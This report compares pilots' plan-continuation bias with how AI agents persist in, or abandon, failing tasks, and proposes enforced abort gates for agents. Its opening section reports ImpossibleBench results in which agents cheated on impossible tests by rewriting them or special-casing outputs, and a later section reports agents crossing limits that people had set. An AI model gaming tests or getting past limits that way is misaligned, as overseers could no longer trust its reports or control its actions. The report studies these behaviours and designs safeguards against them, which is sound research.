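*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) provides evidence on both kinds of mistake. It uses existing programming tasks with tests altered to contradict the written specification. A correct program therefore fails, and an agent can pass only by cheating, perhaps by rewriting the test or by writing code that recognises it and returns the answer needed to pass. Agents could submit up to ten times, and learned after each failure which tests they had failed.

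GPT-5 cheated in 76% of tasks from SWE-bench, a set based on real software projects, when one expected answer was wrong, and in 54% when two tests contradicted each other. On LiveCodeBench, a set of shorter programming problems, it cheated in 2.9% of tasks when one expected answer was wrong.

These agents readily changed their plan from writing a correct program to getting around the test, but they kept the goal of passing it, much as the Little Rock crew changed runways and approaches but kept the same destination.

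The prompt told agents to stop and report flawed tests, so instruction-following doesn't explain the cheating well. Stricter wording reduced cheating on contradictory LiveCodeBench tasks. GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92% under loose instructions to 1% under the strictest, and the rate for o3, an earlier OpenAI model, fell from more than 85% to 33%.

The experiment also required agents to complete a fixed number of turns, so an agent that explained the flaw could not end the run. When Zhong and colleagues let agents finish by flagging the task for a human, cheating on the contradictory SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3, but much less for Claude Opus 4.1. Performance on the original, solvable tasks dropped only slightly, so the agents seldom used this option to avoid work they could do.

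These results are consistent with the models having been rewarded in training for completing tasks, since flagging a task gives the agent another way to finish it. But testing that explanation would require varying how the models were trained, which Zhong and colleagues didn't do.

In the same study, allowing several submissions instead of one raised the cheating rate from 33% to 38%, averaged over the models. Agents may become more willing to cheat after repeated failures, but they also get more chances to cheat, and this comparison can't separate the two effects.

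### Noticing late and giving up early

Most long tasks are possible, so an agent that is failing has to discover that the problem is its approach. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an analysis of 1,794 runs by coding agents, in which the first error usually came early and its symptoms appeared much later. Until the symptoms appear, an agent has little reason to stop.

*PIVOT* (2026) traced agents' wrong answers back to the earliest step where a different choice could plausibly have led to the right one. The most common problem was that the agent ignored information it already had. Because the method starts from a known failure, it is open to the same hindsight bias as accident investigation.

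The judgment that an agent persisted too long is less likely to reflect hindsight when the agent repeats a failed action despite a clear error message. *OdysseyArena* (2026) examined 47 failed runs of Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview in long interactive tasks. In 13 of them (28%), the agent kept repeating invalid actions despite feedback that they had failed. A second attempt can be sensible, as it usually was for the ambulance crews who had failed to intubate a patient, but an invalid command will normally fail again unless something has changed.

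A more common problem, in 38 of the 47 runs, was that the agent settled on a poor strategy without testing others. This resembles premature closure in diagnosis. The sample has the same weakness as the airline accident counts, because it doesn't show how often agents also settled early in successful runs.

*Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (2026) describes two agents that each managed the finances of a simulated company. One kept to its plan too long, and the other stopped doing anything. The first, Qwen3.5-397B, formed an optimistic plan at the start without checking the company's records. It ran forecast after forecast for two years, which reinforced the plan, and put off raising money until the cash had almost run out. This looks like plan continuation, but the agent almost never closed the monthly books, so it may not have known how badly the company was doing.

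GPT-5.4 gathered information in the first month, then relied on it as it grew outdated, until the company ran out of money. It took no action on 99.1% of its turns. An observer who saw only that the original plan never changed might also call this persistence, but the agent had stopped managing the company. These are two selected failures, so they provide little evidence of how common either problem is.

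*Good Judgment, Bad Advice* (2026) tested whether a second model, called a controller, could help an agent working at a computer's command line by monitoring it. The controller judged whether the agent was making progress, lacked information, was stuck repeating a failing approach, or was very unlikely to finish within its budget. Adding such controllers raised the cost of the runs without improving the success rate. Perhaps this is because a warning doesn't supply the better approach that a stuck agent needs. Success rates also don't reflect the benefit of abandoning a hopeless task, so a fair test of the advice to stop would count the steps it saved on tasks the agent could never have finished.

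## Which human mechanisms have counterparts in AI agents

Checking whether a plan still works takes time and computing power, which is partly why the controllers in *Good Judgment, Bad Advice* raised the cost of each run. An agent that checks only occasionally will sometimes continue with a failed plan even if it has no bias and nothing like human pride or fear of loss.

### Persistence without a bias

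AI researchers worked on this problem long before language models. Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, described agents in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions, where an intention is a course of action the agent has committed to. They defined three commitment strategies, or rules for when an agent keeps, reconsiders or drops its plan.

| Strategy | The agent keeps its intention until |
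|---|---|
| Blind | It believes it has succeeded |
| Single-minded | It believes it has succeeded, or no longer believes success is possible |
| Open-minded | It believes it has succeeded, or no longer has the goal |

Telling an agent to keep working until all the tests pass comes close to blind commitment. Rao and Georgeff assume that every agent eventually gives up each intention. A blindly committed agent with an impossible goal can therefore stop only if it wrongly believes it has succeeded.

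An agent with single-minded commitment continues as long as it sees any way to succeed, without weighing costs or better alternatives. The firm at the start of this report needed a 60% chance of success to justify spending another 30, but a single-minded agent would spend it at a chance of 1%.

Rao and Georgeff also describe a mixed agent, which may change its goal but does not reconsider its method once chosen. The Little Rock crew instead kept their goal and changed their method.

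How often an agent should reconsider its plan depends on how fast its surroundings change. *Introducing the Tileworld* (Pollack and Ringuette, 1990) described a simulated robot in an unpredictable world that researchers could adjust. In 1991 David Kinny and Michael Georgeff used a simplified version to compare bold agents, which finished each plan before reconsidering, with cautious ones, which reconsidered at every opportunity. Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, and cautious ones when it changed fast.

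The trade-off is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose a check costs *c*, the plan fails with probability *p* at each step, and each step taken after a failure costs *L*. If the agent checks every *k* steps, a failure goes unnoticed for about half that interval on average, so the cost per step is roughly

*c*/*k* + *pLk*/2.

This is lowest when *k* = √(2*c*/(*pL*)). If *c* is 1, *p* is 0.01 and *L* is 2, the agent should check every 10 steps.

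| Steps between checks | Cost of checking, per step | Cost of late discovery, per step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 1.01 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

Even on the best schedule, an agent wastes about five steps on an average failure and nearly ten on an unlucky one. Someone who saw only the unlucky run might call the wasted steps plan continuation bias.

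If the plan fails four times as often, the best interval falls from 10 steps to 5. If each wasted step counts as a loss of 200 instead of 2, perhaps because the agent's actions are hard to undo, the agent should check at every step. The interval should also be shorter when checks are unreliable. If each check recognises a failed plan only half the time, the agent should check about every six steps, and the total loss rises to about 0.35 per step. This assumes that each check's chance of missing a failure is independent of earlier misses. An agent that misreads the evidence the same way each time gains little from checking more often.

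Agents can also persist because they look only one step ahead. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) tested agents on questions that required following a chain of linked facts. Agents that reasoned step by step typically left the best path within the first few decisions and rarely recovered, although a correct path always existed. Such an agent may never go back to compare its early choice with the alternatives, even if it has no attachment to that choice.

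### Past effort and past choices

AI agents could develop counterparts to human mechanisms in several ways. Language models learn from text that people wrote, so they may reproduce human habits. Developers may reward persistence in training. During a task, the agent's record of its own actions can influence what it does next, and so can the people or other agents it works with.

An agent would show a counterpart of the sunk-cost effect if it continued a plan because of the steps it had already taken. The experiments by Bose and by Xiao and Yu provide only weak evidence for this. Bose suggests that pride and anticipated regret may have no counterpart in a text-based task, though he concedes that his experiment can't establish this.

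Self-justification would require an agent to defend a choice because the choice was its own. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) tested something close to this in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*. They asked Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, to choose between two latitudes for a city, then asked for a final answer. They sometimes showed the model its first answer and sometimes replaced it with "xx". They also told it about a fictional second model that agreed, disagreed or gave no answer.

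Gemma's final answer differed from its first in 13.1% of cases when the first was visible and 32.5% when it was hidden. When the second model gave no answer, Gemma never changed an answer it could see. It also became overconfident in that answer by about 21 percentage points, although it had received no new information.

Simple copying can't explain all of this, because when Kumaran and colleagues replaced the model's correct answer with a wrong one in an easier task, the model changed it 74.5% of the time. But the figure for hidden answers partly measures how much the model's answers vary between attempts. A model that sees its first answer may keep it to stay consistent with the earlier text, with no need to look competent.

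If agents persisted to justify their own choices, they should also persist more with their own work than with somebody else's. Neither Xiao and Yu nor Barkett and colleagues found this. The largest gap Xiao and Yu found was in the opposite direction. Qwen3-Next switched 8 points less often when the prompt described the work as a previous assistant's than when it described the work as the model's own.

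There is therefore good evidence that a model tends to keep an answer already in its context, but only weak evidence that it matters who produced the answer. This makes agents unlike the executives in Boulding and colleagues' experiment, who persisted less when a new person took over. A new agent that reads the old agent's notes may continue the same failing approach.

### Losses and finish lines

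Bose also tested loss framing on gpt-oss-120B. The model chose between a certain result and a gamble, and Bose described the options as either gains or losses. When he presented the choice as routine work, the model took the certain option almost every time under both descriptions. When he told the model it was in a framing experiment and used the textbook disease-outbreak problem, it took the certain option 99.4% of the time when the options were described as gains and 37.5% when they were described as losses. The gap was even larger for an invented logistics problem.

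The model may have learned from human text how people respond in framing experiments, and reproduced those responses when the prompt named such an experiment. If so, the result gives little reason to expect an agent to gamble on a failing plan during ordinary work. But a framing effect is hard to detect in a model that almost always chooses the certain option, and Bose used only one scenario of each kind. The result might have been different if the options had been more evenly matched.

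Other features of a choice's presentation have clearer effects. In *AI Agents Are Sensitive to Nudges*, Cherep (2026) gave language models a decision task designed for people and varied the default option, suggestions and highlighting of information. The models responded far more than people did, sometimes to their advantage and sometimes not. Continuing is usually the default for an agent in the middle of a task, so the same sensitivity could make it persist with a failing plan, but Cherep's task did not involve one.

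Training rewards could make agents more willing to continue as they near completion. Suppose an agent earns 1 for finishing and nothing for stopping, and loses 0.01 for each further step. With 50 steps left, it should continue only if its chance of finishing is above 50%, but with 5 steps left, the threshold falls to 5%. This is the forward-looking rule applied to the agent's reward. If finishing would harm the user and the reward ignores that harm, the agent will be most willing to continue just before it causes the harm.

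None of the agent experiments described in this report varied nearness to completion separately. Researchers could give two agents the same 20 files to convert, telling one agent that these are the last of 200 and the other that they are the last of 22. Somebody else would have converted the earlier files, so neither agent would have put in any earlier effort. If the first agent persisted longer when conversion kept failing, nearness to completion would be the likely reason.

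### Early evidence and long records

Unlike a pilot in slowly worsening weather, an agent may still have the first reading in its record and could compare it with the latest, unless someone has shortened the record to save space. The experiments described here did not test gradual change.

Xiao and Yu tested whether early evidence has too much influence, which is part of Dekker's explanation for why crews continue. Their agents had to answer a question using a search tool. The first page of results always contained one document supporting the right answer, one supporting a wrong answer and one neutral document. Only the order of the two documents that supported an answer varied.

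Putting the wrong document first made nine of the ten models more likely to give the wrong answer, by between 8 and 66 percentage points. For the tenth, Claude Fable 5, too many responses were missing to tell. When the agents received all the evidence in full at the start and did not have to search, order had a detectable effect on only one model.

The early document seems to have misled different models in different ways. When the wrong document came first, Claude Opus 5 often answered without opening the right one, and in 43% of those cases it gave the wrong answer. It never gave the wrong answer in the 58 cases where it opened the right document. MiniMax M2.5 gave the wrong answer 66% of the time even after opening the right document. Claude Opus 5's errors look like premature closure, because reading further would probably have corrected them, whereas MiniMax M2.5 needed to weigh the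 evidence better.

The agents had only three searches or document openings, which gave them more reason to stop early. They may also have treated a top ranking as a sign of relevance, which is often reasonable with a search engine. The experiment is good evidence that order matters, but it doesn't show how agents respond when a situation deteriorates over hundreds of steps.

A long record might also overload an agent, as a fast descent overloads a crew. Xiao and Yu found little sign of this. After ten irrelevant search steps, eight of nine models switched as often as they did with no history. The ninth, Qwen3-Next, switched in 87% of runs instead of 100%. But a typical document in the experiment had only 17 or 18 words, and a real task can produce a far longer record.

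Overload can also increase persistence by making each check take more effort. In the earlier example, if a check takes 4 units of effort instead of 1, the best interval between checks rises from 10 steps to 20. A busy crew or agent that checks half as often may be choosing sensibly, although failures then go unnoticed for twice as long.

### Deference to people and other agents

Deference is among the best-supported mechanisms here. In another of Xiao and Yu's experiments, a user suggested a wrong answer, admitted being unsure and asked the agent to check. Accuracy fell by 15 to 44 percentage points in six of the nine models they could compare. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 showed no detectable drop.

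Asking agents to state their own hypothesis before searching had smaller and less consistent effects. The comparison is imperfect because the agents' hypotheses differed from the user's and were not always wrong. Xiao and Yu also acknowledge that trust in the user, a wish to please and ordinary confirmation bias would all produce the same result. The search tool may also have contributed. It matched words, so an agent that searched for the user's suggested name tended to get documents supporting it.

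Gemma also gave too much weight to disagreement from another model. When Gemma couldn't see its first answer, contrary advice changed its confidence about 2.6 times as much as it should have. On a question with two possible answers, advice that is right 50% of the time gives no information, yet Gemma usually followed it unless its confidence in its first answer was above 77%.

Deference can therefore make an agent abandon a sound plan as well as continue a bad one. The captain of Flight 6560 continued despite repeated objections, whereas Gemma seems more likely to give in to an objection that deserves no weight. But models do not defer to everyone. In Bose's line-judging task, three models followed a unanimously wrong group less than 1% of the time when the prompt did not name the experiment.

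The effect of rank among agents is less clear, because it is uncertain what Barkett and colleagues' escalation rates for pairs of models measured.

### Success that makes a violation routine

An agent could learn to treat a violation as normal without anyone changing the written rule. Suppose it completes 90% of its training tasks when it respects a limit and 97% when it ignores the limit. Ignoring it causes serious damage once in 1,000 tasks. If developers reward only completion, training will favour ignoring the limit.

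Penalising damage during training may not help if the damage is too rare to occur there. If it occurs in 1 task in 1,000, for example, there is a 61% chance that 500 tasks will pass without any. Space shuttles similarly returned safely with damaged O-rings, but NASA's engineers wrote down their reasons for accepting that damage. Training can change an agent's behaviour without leaving a record of the reasons.

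Normalization could also happen within a single task if the agent treats an exception the user granted earlier as permission to make another. To test this, researchers could give agents the same final request after a history with no exceptions, one exception or several, and record how often they break the rule. The experiments discussed above did not do this.

| Human mechanism | Possible counterpart in an agent | Likely route | Evidence |
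|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | Continuing because of steps already spent | Human text, the agent's record | Weak |
| Self-justification | Defending its own earlier choice | Human text, the agent's record | Good that visible answers persist; weak that ownership matters |
| Loss framing | Gambling to avoid a stated loss | Human text | Weak; appeared mainly when the prompt named the experiment |
| Nearness to completion | Persisting more near the end | Training reward | Not tested separately |
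| Slowly degrading cues | Relying on early evidence | The agent's record | Good for the order of evidence; gradual change not tested |
| Overload | Checking less or noticing less in a long task | The agent's record | Weak; one model of nine affected |
| Deference to authority | Accepting a user's mistaken belief | Human text, training reward, several agents | Good, but not in every model |
| Normalization | Repeating violations that went unpunished | Training reward, the agent's record | Not tested |

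### Agents that went past their limits

In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, reported cases in which agents went past limits that people had set for them. This differs from press-on-itis, though it looks similar, because press-on-itis means continuing a plan. An agent that finds a way round a restriction has changed its plan but kept its goal, or whatever stands in for the goal in its training, such as a score.

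Learned pursuit of a score explains that behaviour better than plan continuation does. The closest experimental evidence is ImpossibleBench, in which GPT-5 cheated far less often when it could finish by flagging the problem. An agent attached to its original method would have kept submitting correct programs even though they failed the tests.

In some cases, the agent may instead have failed to recognise the limit, or may have read the user's request as permission to cross it. Its written reasoning can help distinguish these explanations but can't establish which is correct. Like accident files, incident reports also leave out the runs in which an agent reached a limit and stopped.

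Developers could distinguish between the explanations by rerunning such a task in a closed test environment. In some runs they would tell the agent that stopping at the limit counts as success. In others they would place the limit at step 5 or step 50, with the same amount of work left. If agents cross the limit much less often when stopping counts as success, they were probably pursuing the score. If they cross it more often at step 50, their past work is influencing them, which strengthens the comparison with a pilot who has flown too far to want to turn back.

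## Stopping rules fixed in advance, for pilots and for AI agents

A pilot who is far into a flight may not want to turn back, and that reluctance makes it harder to judge whether to do so. Aviation therefore settles some of these decisions before the flight by setting a limit and the point at which the crew must check it. Developers can do the same for an AI agent, but pilots' experience shows that people often ignore such limits even when they know them well.

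### How the limits work

On an instrument approach, the crew descend through cloud without seeing the runway. At the decision height they must go around unless the required visual references, such as the approach lights, are in sight, so they don't have to estimate whether the runway is about to appear. On a basic instrument landing system approach this height is typically 200 feet, about 17 seconds from the ground at a normal descent rate of 700 feet a minute.

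A visibility minimum applies earlier, and the crew may not begin the final approach if the reported visibility is below it. A crew already on the final approach may continue, so at Little Rock it mattered whether the controller's last visibility report came before or after the crew began it.

On take-off the limit is a speed, called V1, beyond which stopping is more dangerous than continuing. Suppose an aircraft on a 2,500-metre runway gains 2 metres per second every second. After the pilot decides to stop, the aircraft holds its speed for two seconds and then loses 3 metres per second every second. If the pilot decides at 146 knots, the aircraft can stop on the runway. If the pilot waits until 156 knots, the aircraft runs off the end at about 88 knots. Airlines plan each take-off so that the aircraft can still get airborne if an engine fails at V1.

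| Rule | What the crew check | Where | What they must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visibility minimum | Reported visibility | Before the final approach | Not start it if visibility is too low |
| Decision height | Whether the required references are in sight | Often 200 feet | Go around unless they are |
| Stabilised-approach limits | Speed, descent rate, path and configuration | Often 1,000 or 500 feet | Go around if any is outside its limit |
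| V1 | Airspeed | During the take-off run | Stop for a serious failure below it, continue above it |

All four rules have a measurable trigger, set beforehand and checked at a known point, and pilots practise the required response in simulators. But only the decision height fully makes stopping the default, because the crew need evidence to continue. Under the stabilised-approach limits, somebody has to notice a breach and act on it. Thiokol's engineers similarly had to show that flying was unsafe before the Challenger launch.

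Pilots can also set such limits for themselves. *The trap of plan continuation bias* (Dingemans and Lythe, 2025) gives the example of a medical helicopter crossing a valley in poor weather. The crew agree to turn around if they can't see a particular mast by a chosen point. Without that agreement, they might be tempted to go a little further and look again.

### How often crews obey

In *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project*, a study for the Flight Safety Foundation, Blajev and Curtis (2017) report that 3.5% to 4% of approaches are unstable and that crews abandon only about 3% of those. Of every 10,000 approaches, roughly 400 are unstable and 12 of those end in a go-around. A couple of airlines told the researchers off the record that their crews comply with go-around policy almost every time, which, if true, shows that low compliance is avoidable.

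Blajev and Curtis estimate that going around could prevent 54% of all accidents. They multiply the 65% of accidents that happen on approach or landing by 83%, the share of runway excursions that a go-around would have prevented. (In a runway excursion, an aircraft leaves the side or end of the runway.) Elsewhere they apply a similar percentage to all approach and landing accidents, which would justify the calculation. If the 83% holds only for excursions, which made up about a third of all accidents, the estimate falls to about 27%.

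Newer figures suggest the problem persists. AIN's trade press article *Go Arounds Are Normal and Expected Outcome* (2026) describes a "concerning negative trend" that the UK regulator found in incident reports and airline data. According to the Civil Aviation Authority's *Safety Notice SN-2026/008* (2026), continuing an unstable approach makes an adverse outcome 80 to 100 times more likely. If the usual rate were 1 in 100,000, a hundredfold increase would raise it only to 1 in 1,000, so a pilot could still continue hundreds of unstable approaches without trouble. The regulator warns that crews and airlines can mistake such safe landings for evidence of an adequate safety margin.

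Estimates of the share of accidents that involve an unstable approach vary widely. The regulator cites an older Flight Safety Foundation figure of 66% of approach and landing accidents, while *Examining Unstable Approaches Risk Mitigating Efforts*, from the airlines' trade association IATA, gives 26% for 2016 to 2020. The two figures cover different periods and may use different definitions.

### Why crews continue

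To find out why crews ignore the rule, researchers working with Blajev and Curtis surveyed 2,340 pilots about their most recent unstable approach or go-around. They randomly assigned pilots who had experienced both within five years to recall one or the other. The table compares these pilots, with ratings out of 6.

| | Recalled going around | Recalled continuing |
|---|---|---|
| Saw the approach as risky or unmanageable | 4.20 | 2.36 |
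| Anticipated a go-around | 4.11 | 3.29 |
| Confident of flying a go-around well | 5.29 | 5.34 |
| Met wind shear | 20% | 13% |
| Had a contaminated runway (for example, wet or icy) | 12% | 6% |
| Thought afterwards that they should have decided otherwise | 1.43 | 4.15 |

Most pilots who continued had not felt in danger. Fatigue, pressure from passengers and confidence in flying a go-around made no significant difference. But the pilots who went around had also met worse conditions more often, so some of the difference in perceived risk was probably justified.

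The comparison is less reliable than random assignment suggests. The go-around group made up 16% of the whole sample and the other group 36%, which is odd if pilots were assigned evenly. Pilots also described their state of mind after they knew how the approach had ended.

Managers gave crews little reason to follow the go-around policy. Fewer than half of the pilots said their company reprimanded people for continuing an unstable approach. In a separate survey of 128 airline managers, only 14 estimated their own company's compliance at below 10%, although it seems to be that low at nearly all airlines. Many airlines' monitoring programmes flag an approach only if it breaks more than one limit, even though the written policy requires a go-around if it breaks any one of them.

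### The danger in going around

A go-around carries its own risks, including loss of control and collision with terrain or another aircraft. Go-arounds are also rare, occurring once in every 340 approaches in data from almost 500,000 flights. A short-haul pilot may therefore fly one or two a year, and a long-haul pilot one every two or three years.

According to Blajev and Curtis, one in ten go-around reports describes a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding a performance limit. Uneventful go-arounds may be reported less often, so the rate among all go-arounds could be lower. In the flight data, aircraft exceeded the maximum speed for the flaps in 2% to 4% of go-arounds, but that is only one kind of problem.

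Delaying a go-around makes it harder, because the crew have less height and time to correct a mistake. Reviewers classified 64 go-arounds from published investigations by risk, and found a delayed decision in 39% of the high-risk cases and 8% of the moderate-risk ones. These are selected cases, however, and a difficult situation could have caused both the delay and the danger.

About one approach in 340 ends in a go-around, or 29 in every 10,000. If crews abandoned all 400 unstable approaches in that 10,000 instead of 12, the total would rise to about 417, roughly fourteen times as many. Pilots would get more practice at go-arounds, but air traffic controllers would have far more aircraft to fit back into the queue. Some of the abandoned approaches would have been only slightly outside the limits, and continuing them might have been safer.

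### A rule that crews might respect

Blajev and Curtis therefore propose moving the compulsory go-around lower. They offered these gates for testing in 2017.

| Height | Required state | If the aircraft is not in that state |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 feet | Landing gear and flaps set | Continue only if it can be fully stable by 500 feet |
| 500 feet | Fully stable | Continue only if it can be stable by 300 feet |
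| 300 feet and below | Fully stable | Go around without hesitation |

The change matches the view of many pilots that they could correct the speed and descent rate until about 500 feet. The pilot monitoring would also announce at every gate whether the aircraft was stable. Because the call is compulsory and factual, a first officer would not have to choose between speaking up and trusting the captain, as the first officer at Burbank did. The pilot flying would answer "Roger" rather than "Landing", since announcing a landing makes it harder to abandon it.

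NASA also relaxed a standard because crews kept surviving, when it accepted damaged O-rings, and the new gates could repeat that mistake. Pilots are confident about correcting an approach at 500 feet partly because they have done it before without an accident. Blajev and Curtis do propose their change openly, though, with a trial before the Flight Safety Foundation adopts it. Berman and Dismukes, in their article for the Foundation, recommend that airlines publish, train and check their limits as firm rules instead of guidelines. An airline could follow both proposals by choosing limits its pilots consider reasonable and then enforcing them.

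Even the new gates would have required the Burbank flight to go around at 1,000 feet, but the crew would have had to work this out while overloaded. On a normal descent path with landing flaps, an aircraft typically loses 10 to 20 knots per nautical mile, or 17 to 33 knots between 1,000 and 500 feet, and Flight 1455 was more than 50 knots too fast at 1,000 feet. A maximum speed at 1,000 feet would spare crews the calculation. By Blajev and Curtis's figures, that maximum would be about 165 knots for an aircraft that should land at 140.

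### When turning back is no longer possible

A correctly applied limit can also fail because the information it relies on is wrong. Lacagnina (2015), in *Past the Point of Safe Return*, describes a New Zealand air force Boeing 757 that flew to Antarctica in October 2013 with 117 passengers. The crew had calculated the last point from which they had enough fuel to return to Christchurch. At that point the forecast met their criteria, and forecasters assured them that the weather would improve. They continued, and about 20 minutes later heard that fog was forming over the only suitable airfield.

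The crew waited nearly two hours between two failed approaches. They then deliberately descended below the published minimum, saw the runway at about 110 feet and landed safely. Investigators considered this appropriate because the crew had no safe alternative. Obeying a minimum height protects an aircraft only if it still has enough fuel to land somewhere else.

The investigators concluded that the crew had met the criteria for continuing, so following them more strictly would not have helped. They recommended that the air force reconsider the risk of using 757s on a route with so few places to land. A larger fuel reserve or a second airfield would have made a wrong forecast much less dangerous.

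### Gates for a database migration

An abort gate applies the same design to an AI agent by stopping the task at a set point unless a measurable condition holds. Suppose an agent has to move 10 million customer records to a new database between 1 and 5 am. Customers can't make changes during that time, and reopening the old service takes an hour. The figures below are invented.

| Gate | Condition for continuing | If the condition fails |
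|---|---|---|
| Before starting | Engineers have restored the latest backup on a test machine, and the agent has completed a rehearsal | Do not start |
| Progress, every 30 minutes | The agent has copied an average of at least 2.5 million records per half hour since the start | Return to the old database |
| Errors, after every batch | The new database has rejected fewer than 1 record in 1,000 since the start, and no account balance has changed | Return to the old database |
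| Retries | No batch has needed more than three attempts or ten minutes | Return to the old database |
| Switch to the new database, by 3:30 | All records are present, balances match, and an engineer approves | Return to the old database |

The start conditions serve the same purpose as a visibility minimum. Testing a restore matters because a backup that nobody can restore can't be used to undo the change. The 3:30 limit works like a turnaround time on Everest, leaving an hour to reopen the old service and half an hour to spare. The agent compares progress and errors with those at the start, because comparing them only with the previous batch could hide a slow decline. The cap on attempts also needs a time limit, as it does in intubation.

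The old database remains complete until the switch, so stopping before then loses only the night's work. Once customers start making changes in the new database, going back would lose those changes. Engineers can postpone this point of no return by copying each new change back to the old database for a week. After that week, the agent needs different instructions, as a pilot does above V1. An agent still instructed to stop at the first serious error might shut down the only working database instead of repairing it.

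Before the switch, the safe state is the old database running normally, with the agent no longer able to write to either database. Halting the agent is not enough to reach that state, because stopping halfway through a batch may leave some records half-written. Each batch should therefore either finish or leave no changes. Engineers can rehearse returning to the safe state before every migration, which gives them far more practice than a long-haul pilot gets with real go-arounds.

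A separate program should count the records, compare the balances and hold the password for the switch. The agent should not be able to edit the program or its limits, since some agents in ImpossibleBench got past a failing test by rewriting it. The engineer who approves the switch should see the program's figures as well as the agent's account of the work. If she doesn't answer by 3:30, the program should treat her silence as a refusal.

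### What a gate is worth

Let *q* be the share of runs that go wrong, *c* the share of those that the gate catches and *S* the saving from each catch. Let *f* be the share of good runs that the gate stops and *K* the cost of stopping one. The average gain per run is

*qcS* − (1 − *q*)*fK*.

Suppose 20% of migrations go wrong, the gate catches 80% of those, and each catch saves 50. The gate also stops 10% of good runs, losing 10 each time. The gain is 8 − 0.8 = 7.2 per run, before subtracting anything for running the checks. The other rows change one or two assumptions at a time.

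| Assumption | Gain per run |
|---|---|
| As above | 7.2 |
| Only 2% of runs go wrong | −0.18 |
| The gate acts late, so each catch saves 5 | 0 |
| The gate catches 95% of bad runs but stops 40% of good ones | 6.3 |
| Operators ignore the gate 97% of the time, regardless of whether the run is good | 0.2 |

With these costs and error rates, a gate is worthwhile only if more than about 2.4% of runs go wrong, so one that helps on a risky task can be a nuisance on a reliable one.

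The last row uses the rate at which pilots ignore their limits. A looser gate might catch only half of the bad runs and stop 2% of the good ones. If operators obeyed it 90% of the time, it would gain 4.4 per run, far more than a better gate that they ignored. This is the argument for relaxing the limits on approaches. Engineers need this compromise less for an agent, because a program that holds the password can enforce the limit every time.

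### Tests of early stopping in agents

An agent could also judge for itself when a task has become hopeless. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this with five models on four kinds of task, including box-pushing puzzles, software repairs and warehouse management. They recorded complete runs and then, for every turn, showed the model the run up to that point. The model either estimated how much more of its budget it would need or declared the task impossible.

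All five models underestimated what remained more often than they overestimated it, on every kind of task. On runs that eventually failed, they still called the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. Lin and colleagues then calculated what would have happened if each run had ended when the model first called the task impossible.

| Model | Failed runs stopped early | Tokens saved on failed runs | False alarms per check on successful runs |
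|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 58% | 64% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56% | 56% | 2.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55% | 50% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3 235B | 46% | 39% | 4.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 37% | 28% | 2.2% |

Tokens are the units of text a model processes, and their number is a rough measure of how much computing a run uses. Stopping early lowered the overall success rate by only 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points, which seems a small loss for the tokens saved. But the savings exclude the tokens used to ask the model for an estimate at every turn, and Lin and colleagues did not test the rule on live runs.

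No model stopped as many failed runs as the hypothetical migration gate. If that gate caught 58% of bad runs instead of 80%, its gain would fall from 7.2 to 5.0. Recognizing failure late is a bigger concern, because an agent that stops with 30% of its budget left saves some computing but may already have damaged the records.

False alarms also add up over a long task. If each check wrongly stops 2.2% of good runs, independently of the others, 20 checks would stop 36% of them. The loss in Lin and colleagues' study was much smaller, partly because many runs lasted only a few turns.

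Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed from the Start*, address this by fixing the total share of good runs that a series of gates may stop. For 90% of good runs to finish, each of five gates can stop only about 2% of the good runs that reach it. If each stopped 10%, only 59% would finish. The gates use the numbers inside the model as it works to predict failure from the first round. With a target of 90%, the series saved 1.5 to 8.8 times as much computing as the best single gate.

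A failure that can be predicted in the first round probably has more to do with the task than with the agent's persistence. Stopping then is more like refusing to begin an approach than like going around. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which a company using another developer's model usually doesn't have.

*StopLoss* (2026) describes a monitor that predicts whether an agent's current run will fail, so it can stop likely failures long before the budget is gone. Its only input is short stretches of the agent's actions and their results, and it is trained on whether earlier runs passed their final check. Unlike the controllers in *Good Judgment, Bad Advice*, it doesn't have to help the agent succeed.

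In ImpossibleBench, GPT-5 cheated much less when it could flag a task for a person, which suggests that agents will often use a legitimate way to stop. The experiment did not test whether the person would then make a good decision. An engineer who approves a hundred harmless requests may stop reading them closely, much as pilots grow used to unstable approaches that end well. Asking for approval once, before the point of no return, therefore seems more sensible than asking at every step. Engineers could test this by planting faults in some requests and counting how many the approver catches.

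### What carries over from pilots to agents

Numerical limits set by someone else carry over well to AI agents. The executives in Boulding and colleagues' study still overrode some of the limits they had committed to, but an agent without the password cannot override the limit on the switch. The compulsory callout is also useful if the agent reports the record count and error rate at every gate, whether or not it sees a problem.

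Bringing in a new decision-maker is less straightforward, because a new agent may start from its predecessor's work. *StopLoss* mentions FailFast–RestartSmart, which stops a failing run and starts another that can reuse the earlier edits. Engineers could compare restarts with and without those edits to learn when they help.

Training first officers to challenge a captain has no close equivalent for AI agents, because a monitoring program can cut off an agent's access automatically. But if the monitor is a language model, it may defer to a user's mistaken belief, as several of Xiao and Yu's agents did, and two copies of one model may miss the same error. Where counting records is enough to detect a problem, a simple count is a safer check than a second model's opinion.

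The Antarctic crew survived by breaking a rule after they had run out of alternatives. A strictly enforced gate takes that option away from an agent, so an engineer needs the power to override the gate. Each exception should apply to only one migration, or repeated waivers could become the normal procedure, as they did for the shuttle's boosters.

There is less evidence on how well gates transfer from one kind of task to another. When Lin and colleagues trained small models to estimate budgets on one kind of task and tested them on another, the models kept only 17% to 36% of their score. A monitor trained on software repairs may therefore work poorly on a migration.

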